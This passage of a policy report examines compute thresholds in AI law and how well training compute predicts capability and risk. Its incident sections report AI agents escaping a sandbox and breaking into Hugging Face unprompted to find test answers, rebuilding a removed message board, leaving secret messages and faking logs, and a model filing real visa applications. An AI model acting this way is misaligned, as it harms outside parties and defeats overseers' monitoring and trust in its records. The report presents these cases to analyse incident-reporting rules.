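A treaty also needs governments that are willing to sign. Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected a slowdown in September 2026 (Park, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). He argued that it is entirely different for a leading country to adjust its speed than for a country trying to catch up to slow itself down. Korea already has safety duties at 10^26 operations, so accepting a compute threshold for safety duties does not commit a government to accepting one for a slowdown.

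### One model under several rules

A developer that sells a model in several places has to compare the model's training compute with each place's threshold. The table shows the results for four language models and includes two of the proposed treaties for comparison.

| Training compute | EU | California (SB 53) | South Korea | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Miotti and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
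| 5 × 10^23 | Ordinary general-purpose model | Not a frontier model | Not covered | Monitoring | No licence needed |
| 4 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Not covered | Ban | Licence needed |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model | Covered if it meets the other two conditions | Ban | Licence needed |
| 2 × 10^27 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model | Covered if it meets the other two conditions | Ban | Ban |

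The same model can also have a different total under each law, since the EU counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data and SB 53 doesn't mention it. In Korea, the total could depend on whether generating the data counts as computation related to training. The practical solution is to record each kind of computation separately and calculate a total for each law.

A developer can file paperwork at different times in different markets, but it usually trains a model only once. If one jurisdiction requires it to protect the model from theft or assess risks during training, it has to do so for the whole run, even if other countries where it sells the model don't require this. Its main alternative is to keep the model out of the stricter market. A treaty's ban on training is harder to avoid this way because it applies where the chips are located, but a developer could move the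 training to a country that hasn't signed. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting exports of AI chips and limiting access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

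## How well training compute predicts capability

The case for compute thresholds begins with the claim that training compute predicts capability. This claim could mean three things. The evidence is strong that a developer gets a better model by using more compute. It is mixed on whether the models trained with the most compute are the best ones released that year. It contradicts the idea that a fixed number of operations, such as 10^26, produces the same capability in any year.

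### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its developer increases the parameters, the training text and the compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They summarised their measurements in a formula that later studies still build on:

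L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. That loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from about seven equally likely options. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between more parameters and more text, the loss falls to 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount, to 1.81, or about six options.

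The formula predicts loss for one kind of model trained on one kind of text, not what the model can do. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models' compute with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing, even though loss was falling as compute increased. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

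### Loss and skill in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

The gap between loss and skill became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and published OpenAI's loss figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI measured these on its own test data, so they aren't comparable with the losses above. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through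 2025.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool, but pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

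Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute also misses the skill that models gain from reinforcement learning. A law that counts all training compute does include reinforcement learning, but in o1's generation of models, that stage used very little compute for the skill it added.

### More compute for one developer

A developer that uses more compute with the same methods can expect a better model. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so its methods had little time to change. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then compared the result with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and improved on it by at least as much as the Llama trend would suggest.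 *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a formula that relates benchmark accuracy directly to training operations and fits well, so compute can be used to predict benchmark accuracy and not only loss.

The largest recent study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 MIT paper by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson. They collected scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and used a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent, corrected for guessing,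 to about 69 percent.

But models from the same company varied widely around this average. After allowing for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th percentile. One company could therefore train two equally good models, one with 10^24 operations and the other with 4.1 × 10^25, and only the second would be above the European threshold.

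The same figure gives a rough estimate of how often the model trained with more compute is the better of two. If efficiency follows a bell curve, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same company and period would score higher about 87 percent of the time. With twice the compute, it would score higher about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Compute is therefore a useful guide to which model is more capable when one training run is much larger than the other, but a weak one when two models fall just either side of a legal threshold.

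### Models released in the same period

Comparing different companies' models adds more variation, because some companies use compute more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers on average, and that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

Compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45 percent across the 122 from major developers. Release period and developer explain some of the rest, but 47 percent of the variation in the full sample, and 36 percent among major developers, comes from differences between individual models. The full sample makes compute look weaker than it is because it contains many fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and compute can't explain differences between versions that share the same compute figure. The figure for major developers is the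 better guide for laws aimed at large companies.

In one of the study's appendix tables, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3 among the smaller half of the major developers' models, but by only 1.6 among the larger half. This is the most worrying result for legal thresholds, which apply at the top of the range, where extra compute made the least difference in this sample.

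Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They took the best-scoring model from each of two periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and broke its score down into parts. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the second's. This is good evidence that companies reached the frontier of early 2025 mainly by training with far more compute than they had used two years earlier. The researchers didn't test how accurately compute ranks the leading models, so a regulator can't use these percentages to determine which of two rival models from 2025 was better.

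The result also depends on a doubtful outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10^27. tmychow's figure of a tenfold increase over GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of that. In the same regression, extra compute would explain about three-quarters of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 with the lower figure, and more than the whole improvement with the higher one. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these outside estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier, so their main conclusion probably holds.

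Some estimates of training compute are based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 flop*, for example, estimates the compute for Claude 3 Opus this way. Using these estimates to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be partly circular.

Training compute seems to have been a poor way to rank the leading models released after GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold each year. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

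### The same number in a later year

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. Because any single test soon becomes too easy, they combined about 40 tests into a single capability score for each of about 200 models. They then compared leading models' scores with their training compute and found that the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

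Other estimates differ widely. In Mertens and colleagues' data, methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a median of 16-fold a year and averages of 44-fold to about 60-fold. The table applies three of these rates to the capability that a developer could have reached with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order.

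| Estimate | Compute falls each year by a factor of | Needed in October 2024 | Needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | 3.5 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, median | 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The last column assumes that each rate held for three years and applied to the most capable models, which is doubtful for the highest rate. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to match the old capability falls well below both the American and European thresholds by late 2026.

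The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Mertens and colleagues' lowest rate leaves out whatever one company does better than the rest. The LessWrong post is about how little compute someone needs to match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern. Among major developers, the smallest model that could reach a modest score of 15 percent needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period they studied than at the start. With small developers included, it needed about 8,000 times less.

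Some of this apparent progress comes from distillation. The model behind the factor of 50 is NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which Mertens and colleagues list at 10^21.4 operations. NVIDIA made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. NVIDIA said this took up to 40 times fewer training tokens than starting from scratch. But the original was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 300 times Minitron's listed total. A company that didn't already have the larger model would have needed much more compute than that total to produce Minitron.

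A dangerous capability stays dangerous after better models exist, so how soon other models catch up may matter more than how far the frontier advances. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the capabilities of frontier models less than a year later.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the fullest sceptical case. At the time, Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, which builds language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and new model designs can all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. Developers can often remove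 a large share of a model's parameters without making it worse, and on some tasks performance even falls as compute rises. A regulator who relies on compute will therefore examine some weak models and miss some strong ones.

Cohere's main examples are small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But the laws' thresholds are measured in operations, and Falcon took only about five times as many to train. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 on about 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 also came out seven months later, and at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, better methods would account for a factor of nearly three in that time. The example is therefore better evidence that old thresholds become outdated than that compute can't rank models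 of the same age.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, since a first filter doesn't have to rank models precisely. They expected methods to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust, but accepted that regulators should rely more on other measures if scaling laws stop holding.

The later data support Hooker's claim that individual models with the same compute differ enormously. The factor of 41 is larger than a casual reader of the scaling-law papers would expect. The data also support Heim and Koessler's claim that a hundredfold or greater difference in compute is still informative, at least among models of the same period, but their assumption that change would be gradual now looks less safe. OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster within a year. OpenAI hasn't said how much extra compute it used, but Anthropic attributes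 much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

### DeepSeek below the European threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with extra reinforcement learning that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

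Better methods and normal variation between models could explain the gap in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's model, though many people took it as proof that compute no longer mattered. V3 came out five months later, and if methods improve sixfold a year, that accounts for a factor of about two. DeepSeek's better design and data would have to account for the remaining factor of five or six, which is well within the normal spread between models. Regulators should expect cases like this regularly. In this case, one of the best open models in the world fell below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

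### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released in February and August 2025, are a harder case for the premise that training compute predicts capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Continuing the earlier trend would have required around 10^27 operations for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Yet GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.5, by as much as a typical year of progress at the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale.

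Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on reasoning, a technique in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. This allowed the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate, and it varies by benchmark.

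A reasoning model uses more inference compute because it generates far more text for each answer. Part of the computation therefore moves from training to use, where the laws don't count it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that extra inference could let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26, but it offers no measurement of this hundredfold reduction. Epoch AI's factor of ten has more evidence behind it.

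Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, so this stage would soon make up a large part of the total. Total training compute would then predict capability better again, though pre-training compute alone would still predict it poorly.

### Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites an online clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at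 the frontier less closely than people expect, and that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss some capable models.

Four days earlier, David Sacks had said that leading models used around 10^27 operations, more than ten times as much. EconoTimes, which reported his remarks, gave no source for the figure and named no models. The figure is close to what we would expect from the old trend. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and three years of growth at the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler cite would bring that to 1.3 × 10^27.

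Both men could be right about different models. McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information, guesses in the discussion backslashN started that the Mythos and Fable models are above that level. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, written before McCandlish's statement, puts one training run, probably that of Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. The largest run in Epoch AI's public data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. So 10^27 may be a fair figure for the very largest runs, but a company can build a frontier model with less. Any argument that 10^25 is far too low because leading models use a hundred times more is based only on the largest runs.

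McCandlish has an interest in this debate, since Anthropic supports a 10^25 threshold. But he said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient. Unlike Sacks's figure, his statement is first-hand evidence about Anthropic's own models.

McCandlish said people had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models take, and Nesov now thinks his own outside estimate for one group of them, 3 × 10^26, may have been about four times too high. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Until more of them publish it, outsiders can't calculate how closely compute and capability are related among the leading models of 2026.

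## How well training compute predicts risk

The second premise of the case for compute thresholds is that more capable models are riskier. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. Greater capability can raise both likelihood and severity. A model that is better at hacking can break into better-defended systems and lets less skilled people attempt attacks.

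Cybersecurity supports this premise well. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators in August 2026 that the company's model had scored close to zero on its hacking tests two years earlier (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). By April 2026, she said, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Improving the models' general coding ability had also improved their ability to hack.

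### What training compute leaves out

Risk also depends on what a model is for and what people do with it after training, neither of which changes the amount of compute used to train it. A weather model can't write malware, however large it is. A language model that can write malware is much more dangerous with an internet connection. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found three test runs in which its models broke into real organisations' systems, because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models used very basic techniques, and they would have harmed nobody on an isolated network.

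Guru said that one of those models was not a frontier model, though she gave no compute figure, and asked whether the legal thresholds should be lower. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The harm was trivial, and it came from the model's access to a live website.

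Risk also depends on a model's safeguards, such as filters, which can be added or removed with little effect on training compute. Guru said the ones on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three intrusions. A company that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users or cut them off. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the legislators that people who download a model can quickly remove its guardrails, even if an update puts them back. But a model without guardrails can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that company used a Chinese open model to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked it from processing the attack data.

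Misuse becomes more likely as a model gains users. If one user in a million tries to do something catastrophic, a model with 1,000 users will probably never be used for such an attempt, while one with 100 million users will be used for about 100. Attackers can also combine models. Guru described attackers who split an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to weaker open models and use a frontier model for the rest. A law based on each model's compute separately can't account for the danger of the combination.

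### Biological design models

Biological design models learn patterns in DNA or proteins and propose new sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 22% of the European threshold and 2% of the Californian one.

Researchers have used smaller Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people. To limit misuse, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. But the model is open, and Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning it on viruses that infect humans could restore some of the ability it lacked because of that exclusion.

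In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two dangers that correspond roughly to the likelihood and severity of an attack. Language models could help more people attempt one, and biological design tools could help skilled people make something worse than anything found in nature. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations targets the first danger and mostly misses the second. The second may be unlikely, because an expert still needs a laboratory to turn a design into a virus, but its possible severity is very high.

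Biden's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered both Evo 2 and a model of the same size trained only on crop genomes. For biological models, the training data is probably a better predictor of danger than the number of operations, and a rule could use both.

### Bias, deepfakes and anticipated dangers

Training compute is nearly irrelevant to many everyday harms. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022, took about 150,000 hours of A100 chip time to train, according to its developers. If the chips ran at 40 percent utilisation, that is about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. People have used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. An employer can discriminate with a simple statistical model that takes seconds to train, and the harm depends mainly on how many applicants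 the employer screens with it.

The EU deals with such cases according to how people use a system. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas as examples of what companies would have to report if the effect is large enough. Neither example depends on the size of the training run.

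Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they never meant them for these harms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to sexual imagery and racial bias. It argues that they are meant for "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models don't have yet but may develop soon, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It predicts that these abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and so recommends that governments have those models tested and restrict them only if the tests reveal a danger.

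This answers the examples of bias and deepfakes well, since one law doesn't have to prevent every harm. It is less convincing for biological design models, whose dangers are also new and potentially large. The argument also depends on new dangers appearing first in the largest training runs. That looks less certain now that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. For such cases, the article suggests also covering smaller models with similar capabilities, which it calls "a bit of a fudge".

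### The two kinds of error

A threshold can err by covering a model that poses little risk or missing one that poses a lot. The table sorts four models by the European threshold. Calling a model dangerous is partly a matter of judgement, and "low risk" here means low by the standards of late 2026.

| | More than 10^25 operations | Fewer than 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Correctly covered: Claude Mythos Preview, if outside guesses about the size of Anthropic's Mythos models are right | Missed: a model like Evo 2, if someone fine-tuned it successfully on viruses that infect people |
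| Low risk | Unnecessarily covered: Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and is far behind today's leading models | Correctly left out: Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 operations |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would correctly exclude Llama 3.1, but it could also exclude some of Anthropic's most capable models. The law would still not cover the biological model.

The duty a threshold triggers determines how much it matters when the threshold misses a dangerous model or covers a safe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm on average. A reporting requirement costs the developer $100,000 per model and reduces that harm by 5 percent. A licence requirement reduces it by 80 percent, but the delay costs $50 million per model.

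| Duty | Cost of covering a harmless model | Cost of missing a dangerous model | How many times greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $100,000 | $50 million | 500 |
| Licence | $50 million | $800 million | 16 |

Both errors do more harm under a licensing requirement than under a reporting requirement, but the harm from covering harmless models increases by a much larger factor. With these numbers, a government could justify requiring the developers of up to 500 harmless models to report in order to catch one dangerous model, but it could justify requiring licences for only up to 16 harmless models.

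Reporting rules can still be too broad. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, points out that incident reporting is a relatively light burden because developers only have to report when something goes wrong. But it warns that overly broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports among useless ones. It recommends starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and expanding it later. SB 53 started narrow, and within seven months of its taking effect, an important case arose that its definitions did not clearly cover.

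### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. AI agents running on these models escaped and reached the internet. Without being told to attack another company, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

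Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers five days later. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the evaluation group METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that other agents had improvised. It also found that 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

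John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that three unusual conditions had combined: the agents had found a way to pass information between separate tests, one research model was highly persistent, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Training compute might help predict the model's persistence, but it can't predict the other two. A regulator who knew only the models' training compute would have had no reason to think they were more dangerous in July than in any other month.

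There were warning signs. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI found and removed the message board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. A duty to report near misses could have alerted the state before any outside company was harmed.

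### Why California did not require a report

Snow told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, but he didn't say which threshold he meant. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replied with a list that mixed the compute test, a spending test and the amount of harm. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, so a financial threshold can't be the explanation, which leaves the compute threshold and the definition of an incident.

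*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the known financial damage was limited. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

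When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evidence that they did is stronger now, because Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

The law's exception for tests applies only to a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this condition was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

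The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. One could argue that 700 agents jointly attacking a company without instructions demonstrated a materially higher risk, but Arnold and Llerena thought a breach with limited damage was too far removed from mass injury or $1 billion in losses. They also objected that a developer has to report an incident only if it shows a higher risk, when officials often need a report to find out whether it does.

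The definition alone therefore explains why California did not require a report, even if every model involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The compute threshold could also have ruled out a report, because each category that concerns a model's behaviour or the theft of its weights applies only to frontier models, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not, by itself, have made this incident reportable.

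Later statements also suggest that the definition was the main problem. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) doesn't mention any request to change the compute threshold. In September, Mission Local reported that the emergency services office said SB 53 isn't supposed to cover every security incident at AI companies. That explanation is about the type of incident, not the size of the model.

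New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws have the same gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and it recommends independent investigations of the serious ones. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

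### The dispute over European law

The dispute under the EU AI Act is whether the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents covers models during testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. He relies on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release, and reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. The model with the largest confirmed role was an internal research model that OpenAI never released.

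In reply, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. A second reply is that the exclusion for research doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, although according to MLex (2026) it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters's reading fits the general wording of the exclusion, but it would mean that a developer could avoid the duty when its unreleased model attacked a real company, even if the developer didn't intend it. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of addressing risks from a model's development.

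OpenAI did notify the European authorities, so the AI Office learned of the incident whether or not the law required a report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no official report on another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did file a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for strange behaviour that has no concrete consequence.

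Data-protection law avoids some of these difficulties because it starts from what happened to the data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that in the UK and the EU, the rules on reporting a personal data breach are the same whether or not a human carried out the attack. Those rules don't require an estimate of the attacking model's training compute.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

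Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He cited "the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

The vetoed bill's definition of an incident supports him. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. That describes the agents' attack well. The bill didn't require anyone to have been hurt, and for this kind of incident it didn't require deception.

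Under SB 1047, a developer could still have argued that an intrusion with limited damage did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, the bill's main examples of critical harm. A similar condition caused the most difficulty under SB 53. SB 1047 also had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and added a cost test, so if the models were too small for SB 53, they were also too small for SB 1047. Wiener's view is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without the compute and cost figures.

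Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up audits and requiring companies to prevent a loss of control. The bill's shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it. An auditor who examined OpenAI's monitoring beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing the intrusion.

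## Choosing the number and counting the models above it

No amount of training compute separates dangerous models from safe ones. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. Lawmakers therefore need some other reason for choosing a number, and the number varies widely depending on the reason they use.

### Three ways to choose a level

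Lawmakers can set the threshold above every existing model, so that the law applies only to new ones. Biden's October 2023 executive order did this. The reasoning is that a much larger model may have abilities nobody has seen before, while people already have some experience with the older ones. Cohere objects that such a law can leave out the risks of models already in use. The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a lawmaker using this method in late 2026 would probably set the threshold at 10^27.

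Another method is to find the models that have shown a dangerous ability and set the threshold low enough to include them. The threshold then depends on which of those models was trained with the least compute. If the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are dangerous enough to regulate, the threshold has to be below 10^26.

Lawmakers can also set the threshold at an amount of compute that only large companies can afford. Under the H100 assumptions used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. If the compute that a dollar rents has grown at the same rate since Clark's calculation in 2024, $100 million now buys about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. This method protects small developers, but it is not directly connected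 to danger.

For late 2026, the three methods give about 10^27, a figure below 10^26, and 1.6 × 10^26. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* shows how quickly such numbers become outdated. It describes 10^26 as above the frontier, a level that would apply to models with new abilities that are hard to predict. It puts 10^25 at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous, and 10^24 below it, which would be the most cautious level but might burden developers unnecessarily. A month before the paper came out in March 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

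### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

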